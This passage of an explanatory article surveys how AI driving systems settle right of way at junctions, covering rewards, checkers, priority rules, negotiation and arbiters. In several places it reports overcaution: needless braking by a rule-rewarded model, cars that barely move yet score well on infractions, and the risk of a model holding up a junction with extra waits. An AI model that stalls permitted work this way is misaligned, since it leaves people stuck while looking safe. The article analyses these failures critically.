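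Cole planned to compare the trained model with the original on collisions, deadlocks, clearance time and jerk. When the thesis entered the university's repository in July 2026, Cole described these results as pending. In the final chapter, Cole reports fewer collisions after training, but also says that the program so far only calculates rewards and does not change Alpamayo-R1. The thesis therefore contributes a training design and a set of test scenes, but provides no evidence yet that rewarding predictability reduces crashes or deadlocks.

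### Traffic rules in the reward

Another approach is to write down the traffic rules and reward the model for following them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) did this in November with three parts of the UK Highway Code: speed suited to the conditions, following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. A second, fixed model lists what is in the image, such as a wet road or a child at a crossing. A logic program then works out which rules apply and checks whether each candidate action, projected a short time ahead, follows them.

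Every rule that applies scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. The reward is

R = average score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared distance from the expert's action

When two rules apply, the first two terms add up to 0.025 if the action breaks one rule and 1.05 if it satisfies both. The last term keeps the model's driving close to the expert's.

The model first learned by copying an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. Training with this reward then raised the share of rule checks it passed from 92.9 to 97.6 percent on about 3,600 held-out images. The model improved most at giving priority to pedestrians and cyclists, where its average score rose from −1, meaning a violation every time, to +1.

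But when driving straight, the best version also braked more often, in 38.7 percent of cases compared with about 30 percent for two versions trained by slightly different methods. It accelerated in 4 percent of cases instead of about 10. Dagda and colleagues see this as a sign of better compliance, but it could equally include needless braking, which they did not measure. Slowing down never breaks any of the three rules, so only the expert term discourages it.

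The paper's ablation adds to this doubt. Priority violations rose from zero to 6.1 percent when the model was trained without the priority rule. But they also rose when that rule was kept and another was dropped, to 5.4 percent without the speed rule and 4.4 percent without the following-distance rule. If the model had learned when to yield from the priority rule, removing the others should have made little difference. A general habit of slowing down would fit these numbers better. Running the same checks on copies of the images with the pedestrian removed would show whether the model learned when to yield or just to slow down.

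None of the three rules covers which of two cars goes first at a junction. In principle, the logic program could include a rule that checks which road has the stop sign or which car is on the right. The evaluation would also have to change, because Dagda and colleagues tested on recorded images, where other cars can't respond.

### Settling priority without the sign

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen penalised a driving model for crashes but didn't teach it priority. The model was a small network with no language component. It was trained by self-play, in which copies of it drove all the moving cars and learned from the results. The training used a map of Tartu in Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy the system. The reward didn't penalise crossing a stop line. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the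 team wanted the car to stop only when it had to let someone pass.

They then built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene, so the test gave no evidence that the policy used them.

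The two copies had evidently learned some way to settle who goes first, and it worked at least in these scenes. They had no crashes in 63 runs, though the exact 95 percent interval for the crash rate extends to 5.7 percent. The policy also avoided many needless stops. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of its stop-sign violations in CARLA and found that it had nobody to yield to in 62 percent of them. In another 24 percent, it stopped for another car, but before or after the proper place. The remaining 14 percent were dangerous.

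Those dangerous cases show the weakness of a convention that only copies of the policy share. In CARLA, the other cars run on different software, and two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles there happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. In most of the 63 scenes, the policy would need a human driver on a main road in Tartu to give way to a car behind a stop line, which the driver would not expect to do.

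## Checks, tie-breaking rules and messages around the model

Even a well-trained model will sometimes choose "go" at the wrong moment, so developers put safeguards around it. A checker can block a dangerous choice, a fixed priority rule can settle ties, and cars can exchange messages to agree on an order before they reach the junction, but each of these can also leave cars standing still.

### A checker that can overrule the model

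Rules that make a car brake when it gets too close to another are older than language-model drivers. One well-known set, RSS, dates from 2017. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to put such a check around a language model. The model makes the tactical decisions, and a safety verifier checks them before they reach the car.

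At a junction the checker can be simple, because "go" does no harm while the car can still stop. A small program, separate from the model, could repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. Measure the speed of both cars and their distances to the conflict area.
2. Calculate where the model's car would come to rest if it kept going until the next check and then braked.
3. If it would stop short of the conflict area, let "go" stand, since the next check can still cancel it.
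4. If it would not, calculate when the car would leave the conflict area and the earliest time the other car could reach it. Let the car go if it would be out in time, and otherwise brake now.
5. Once the car is inside the conflict area, keep it moving until it is out, unless something blocks its way.

If the model's car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop, including a 0.2-second delay from the gap between checks and the brakes' response. The program therefore doesn't interfere until the car is 12 metres from the conflict area. If the conflict area and the car are each 5 metres long, the car must then travel 22 metres to clear the area, which takes 2.2 seconds. Another car 17 metres away at the same speed would arrive in 1.7 seconds, so the program brakes. From 32 metres away, the other car would need 2.45 seconds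 even if it accelerated at 2.5 metres per second squared, so the program lets the model's car continue. A language model queried once a second would have to decide 9 metres earlier, even if it replied instantly.

This check prevents crashes that come from a late or careless "go", but it can't decide which car goes first. Suppose two cars have stopped, each 2 metres from the conflict area. Accelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared, each car needs 3.1 seconds to clear the area, and the other could reach it in 1.3 seconds. A checker that allows for the other car starting at any moment will block both cars forever, while one that assumes a stationary car will stay stopped will let both start together and then have to stop them.

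### AutoAgent0: fewer collisions, more cars that never arrive

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026), by a team from UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas and Stanford, reports the most detailed recent measurements of a checker's drawbacks. The team added a checker to existing driving networks that propose paths. If the checker rejects every proposed path, a language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) picks a recovery manoeuvre from a list of 15, such as waiting, creeping forward or passing an obstacle. A program turns that choice into candidate paths, which the checker can also reject.

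The checker gives each path a score:

score = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L)/12

N is 0 if the path hits a vehicle within 1.5 seconds or a pedestrian within 3 seconds (longer if the car needs longer to stop), and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if the path ends off the road, and P is 0 if it passes too close to a pedestrian. T is 0 if the path comes close to hitting anything. E measures progress relative to a car moving at 5 metres per second, and L is 0 if the path ends too far from the middle of a lane. The checker accepts a path that scores at least 0.43.

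Raising the minimum score doesn't necessarily make the car safer. A plan to stand still has E = 0, and a plan that cuts close in front of another car has T = 0, so either can score at most 7/12, or 0.58. Both can pass when the minimum is 0.43, and both fail if the developer raises it to 0.60. At 0.84, the car has to plan to cover about 12 metres in the next four seconds, so the checker rejects any plan to wait for another car. If the search for a recovery path then fails, the system brakes.

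The team tried several minimum scores on 34 simulated routes, each limited to 180 seconds. The table converts the published rates to counts.

| Minimum score | Successful routes | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

Raising the minimum from 0.43 to 0.84 removed two collisions and added ten timeouts, in which the car had stopped or nearly stopped. The rise in timeouts is too large to be chance, but the fall in collisions could be. Having no collisions on 34 routes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 10 percent.

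A larger test on 200 routes separates the parts of the system.

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the checker | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With the checker and better detection of objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The checker alone prevented nearly four out of five collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. Many cars that would have crashed now stopped and stayed stopped. The recovery manoeuvres got cars moving again but nearly tripled the collision rate, an increase that reporting only the success rate would hide. Braking alone did worse on 160 of these routes, where adding RSS lowered the success rate from 63.8 to 55.6 percent.

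The checker also depends on accurate information about the scene. When the simulator supplied the true positions of all objects, the success rate rose to 90.3 percent.

The results don't transfer directly to a junction. The routes test rare situations, such as animals crossing or a lane blocked by construction, rather than right of way. The checker assumes that other vehicles will keep their current controls, so two stopped cars that both used it could both get permission to start. Checking one path typically took 12 milliseconds, but a request to Claude Opus 5 took about 4.7 seconds. The simulator paused traffic while a recovery request was pending, whereas the other cars at a real junction would have kept moving.

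### What a priority rule has to guarantee

A priority rule can break the tie that a checker leaves. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, define exactly what such a rule should achieve. In their model, time passes in rounds, and the car at the front of each queue either goes or stays. A move is a pair of lanes, the one by which the car enters and the one by which it leaves. Two moves are compatible if two cars can make them in the same round. A protocol then needs two properties:

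- **Safety:** cars with incompatible moves never go in the same round.
- **Liveness:** every car that arrives eventually gets through.

A crash rate measures only safety, which cars that never move satisfy completely. Deadlocks and timeouts are evidence about liveness, which requires each car to cross eventually but sets no deadline, so a tester still has to choose one. With the formal definitions, a developer can prove both properties for a fixed rule. A proof covers every pattern of arrivals, whereas 300 crash-free runs only show a crash rate below 1 in 100.

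If four cars going straight reach an all-way stop together and each waits for the car on its right, they can all end up waiting outside the intersection or, as Li and colleagues point out in their leader-follower study, stuck in the middle of it.

Ranking the arms so that one comes first breaks the loop. The arms can take turns being first, clockwise from the north. The car on the first arm goes, and so does any other car whose move doesn't conflict with the moves already chosen.

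| Round | First in turn | Also goes | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | South | East and west |
| 2 | East | West | Nobody |

All four cars are through in two rounds. The rule is safe because it only adds compatible moves. It is live because first place passes to the next arm each round, so the car at the front of any queue waits at most three rounds, or nine seconds if each round takes three. If the north arm were always first, a steady stream of traffic going straight from the north could keep the east arm waiting forever, and the rule would be safe but not live.

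Taking turns adds little waiting, but every car needs a way to determine whose turn it is. A car that has just arrived has no record of the previous round. The cars could use their satellite navigation clocks to determine the turn, but the schedule would then work like a traffic light that some drivers couldn't see.

Alpturer and colleagues use radio instead. Each car can broadcast to those nearby, and cars at the front of their queues can reach one another unless equipment fails. The protocols remain safe and live when a transmitter breaks down or loses some messages, and they can accommodate older cars without radio. These guarantees cover communication failures but not drivers who enter out of turn.

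### When a human driver ignores the rule

If a human driver on the east arm goes during the north arm's turn, a car from the north that relies on the rule alone will enter as well, and the two may collide. The rule should therefore only give a car permission to try, and the checker should withdraw that permission if the conflict area is not free. The car should also keep its turn until it has used it, or a few impatient drivers could take the turn from it repeatedly. Even then, liveness depends on the people at the junction, because the car never gets across if another driver is always willing to push in. Fox and colleagues identified this weakness in vehicles that always yield.

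A driver who doesn't move when it is their turn causes the opposite problem. The rule can pass the turn on after, say, four seconds, but that driver may set off at the same moment, so the checker also has to cover this case.

People also expect cars to go in the legal order, so the program should follow it wherever the law settles who goes first, and use the clockwise order only to break a loop. Otherwise its cars would follow a convention that people don't share, as happened with the self-trained policy that expected cars on the main road to give way.

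### Cars that negotiate

Cars could use messages to settle cases that no fixed rule covers. In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars negotiate in ordinary language, each running Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. Cars whose planned paths conflict form a group and take turns sending messages, which may state an intention, make a request or answer one. An evaluator then scores the result for safety, efficiency and agreement, and its criticism goes into the next round. There are at most three rounds, and a separate planner keeps driving each car in the meantime.

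*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changed the negotiation so that the models consider several plans in each round instead of one, and added a check for models that stick with a bad plan. Both teams used the same set of tasks, in which two to eight cars have conflicting routes. A task counts as a success only if the cars finish without a penalty. The table gives the results without pedestrians or cyclists.

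| Method | Crossings | Merges | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order from traffic rules | 72% | 90% | 25% |
| CoLMDriver | 72% | 92% | 50% |
| CoLMIN | 78% | 90% | 63% |

CoLMDriver succeeded at crossings exactly as often as a fixed order did. The percentages are consistent with a set of 18 crossing tasks, so CoLMIN's lead is a single task. Huang and colleagues left the fixed order out of their comparison, although that result matters most to someone deciding whether to add negotiation. Language may help more with lane changes, where it is less obvious who should go first, but those percentages are consistent with a set of only eight tasks.

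In CoLMIN's ablation, the version with several plans but no reflection has the same driving score and route completion, to two decimal places, as a partial version of CoLMDriver in the earlier paper. This match needs an explanation, so the separate benefit of proposing several plans is uncertain.

Negotiation can nearly stop traffic. When Liu and colleagues let cars negotiate without first sorting them into groups, the cars covered only 10 percent of their routes on average and completed no task. This version also had the best infraction score of the five they tested, because cars that hardly move have few collisions.

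The replies are slow as well. Negotiations in CoLMIN took 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.1 for a baseline, though 86 percent ended in agreement, compared with 34 percent for the baseline. CoLMDriver's cars can communicate within 70 metres. Two cars on perpendicular roads that are 70 metres apart are each about 50 metres from the crossing, so at 10 metres per second they would reach it in five seconds and would have to slow down or wait while their models negotiated. Including reply times in the simulation lowered driving scores by about 7 percent for CoLMDriver and 3 percent for CoLMIN, but both teams measured this only for merges.

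Huang and colleagues describe both basic kinds of failure. In one run, a car finished its route but hit another vehicle at a conflict point. Another run timed out after 4 percent of the route.

### Messages can make things worse

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini in six simulated situations to measure what happens when models can send messages but haven't learned how to use them. In three of these, the cars have to negotiate an overtaking manoeuvre, a highway merge or a highway exit. The two at junctions involve sharing what one car can see and another cannot, so they don't test which car goes first.

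| Share of cars in a collision | Untrained, silent | Untrained, with messages | Trained, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 90% | 88% | 3% |
| Highway merge | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| Highway exit | 33% | 53% | 18% |
| Left turn with a blocked view | 93% | 86% | 7% |

At the highway exit, the collision rate rose from 33 percent without messages to 53 percent with them. Each figure comes from three sets of 30 runs, and results varied a lot between sets, so the increase may be partly chance. Some messages didn't help the cars agree, and the models sometimes failed to act on messages that made sense to a human reader.

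Training did not change the model itself. After a failed run, the models discussed what had gone wrong, and the strategy they agreed on was added to their later prompts. With practice, their messages shrank to words such as "hold" and "go". This suggests that open-ended language may have been useful mainly for working out a code that the cars could then use on its own.

GPT-4o-mini took about 10 seconds per decision. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful runs. The smaller model replied in under half a second and had a collision rate of 3 percent at the highway exit.

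### A central arbiter

In direct negotiation, every car must reach the same conclusion, whereas a central arbiter decides for all of them. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) simulates a four-way junction without traffic lights, where each car declares its route, its priority class and how much saving energy should count. When a car comes within 400 metres, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite receives a summary of all the approaches and assigns each one a role. CLEAR means proceed, YIELD means let the other approach pass, and SHARE lets two congested approaches move at the same time, both at reduced speed.

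The roles take effect in the last 200 metres, so the model has about 14 seconds to reply at 50 kilometres per hour. It needed 1.6 on average. An ordinary program then converts the role into a speed:

speed of the yielding car = its distance / time until the other car is clear

Suppose a bus with priority is 120 metres from the junction, travelling at 13.9 metres per second. It needs 8.6 seconds to reach the junction and about 0.9 seconds to cross it, or 9.5 seconds in total. A car 100 metres away on the other road gets an advised speed of 100/9.5, or 10.5 metres per second, so that it arrives as the bus leaves and doesn't have to stop.

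In heavy traffic, LIDSA cut the average waiting time by 93 percent and the longest queue by 61 percent compared with fixed-cycle traffic lights, but these gains may not be due to the language model. The model has to follow a fixed order of precedence, with emergency vehicles first, and the team chose it partly because it applied the rules correctly 99.3 percent of the time. LIDSA also stores the model's answers and reuses them in similar situations, which covered up to 98.8 percent of lookups in medium traffic. An ordinary program could apply the same order without any delay, but the comparison didn't include one.

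The safety margins are thin. The formula can add extra time between the two cars, but Lakas and colleagues set this to zero in their experiments. A separate watchdog divides the junction into tiles and slows a car to 2 metres per second if it shares a tile with a car on a conflicting route. Depending on the size of the tiles, the cars may already have touched by then.

### What messages depend on

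All of these systems need cars equipped to communicate. The arbiter can't slow down a car that doesn't receive its advice, and one such car on a conflicting road can make the plan fail for the others. Direct negotiation is less vulnerable to this problem because two equipped cars can still reach an agreement, but they have to treat everyone else as an obstacle that may move.

The systems also rely on honest messages. In LIDSA, a car that falsely declares itself an ambulance gets CLEAR, and traffic on every conflicting approach has to yield. Promises to yield can also do harm if both sides receive one, as in the Chicken stories of Cobben and colleagues. A message such as "I will wait" should therefore bind the car that sends it, and a program should check that the car has stopped. Late messages are dangerous because "go ahead" may have been safe when the car sent it but unsafe when it arrives.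 Each message needs an expiry time, after which the receiving car goes back to the priority rule.

Pedestrians and most drivers have no receiver, so a car would have to show or speak its message. Cui and colleagues chose ordinary language partly so that people could eventually take part, but only models exchanged messages in their tests. Everyone who can see a sign that reads "go ahead" may think it is for them, a problem that addressed radio messages avoid. A sign that states only what the car is doing, such as "stopped" or "moving off", is safer because it leaves the priority rule unchanged and gives no assurance about what other drivers will do.

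### Dividing the decisions at one junction

As an example, human drivers share an all-way stop in California with one car whose language model takes five seconds to reply. The car approaches at 10 metres per second. One reasonable division follows.

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Is this an ordinary all-way stop, or is something unusual going on? | Language model |
| Whose turn is it? | Priority rule |
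| Will the conflict area stay free for long enough? | Checker |
| How hard should the car accelerate or brake? | Conventional controller |
| Should the car wait a little longer than the rule requires? | Language model, once per turn |
| What should the car do if nobody has moved for 30 seconds? | Language model, subject to the checker |
| What does the car's sign show? | Controller, from what the car is actually doing |

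The model gets its first request 100 metres from the junction. Its reply arrives at 50 metres, well before the last 20 metres in which the car has to brake gently. The reply might mention a police officer directing traffic or a fire engine coming the wrong way, which a fixed rule would miss. If no reply arrives, the car treats the junction as an ordinary all-way stop.

Suppose the car stops 2 metres short of the conflict area at the same moment as a human driver on its left. The car legally has the right of way. The checker finds the area free, and the car moves off at 2.5 metres per second squared. Half a second later, the human driver pulls out and the checker triggers a stop. Even if the car keeps accelerating for the 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, it comes to rest after about 0.9 metres, still outside the conflict area. It would also stop in time if the checker triggered the stop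 at any other point in roughly the first 0.8 seconds after the car moved off. The language model's next reply would have come several seconds too late to help.

After those 0.8 seconds, the car can no longer stop in time and has to keep going. If the human driver pulls out only then, he could reach the conflict area about a second before the car has left it, and would have to brake. The checker can't remove this risk, but the language model may be able to reduce it before the car sets off, for example by detecting that the driver is looking away or edging forward. This is why the model can still request a longer wait.

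That power needs a limit, or an overcautious model could hold up the junction as before. One extra wait of three seconds per turn would be enough to let an inattentive driver go first. The model can delay the car, but it can't start the car out of turn or override the checker. The developer should log each extra wait and what the other driver did next. If the other driver hardly ever pulls out during these waits, the waits are needless and the developer can take this decision away from the model too.
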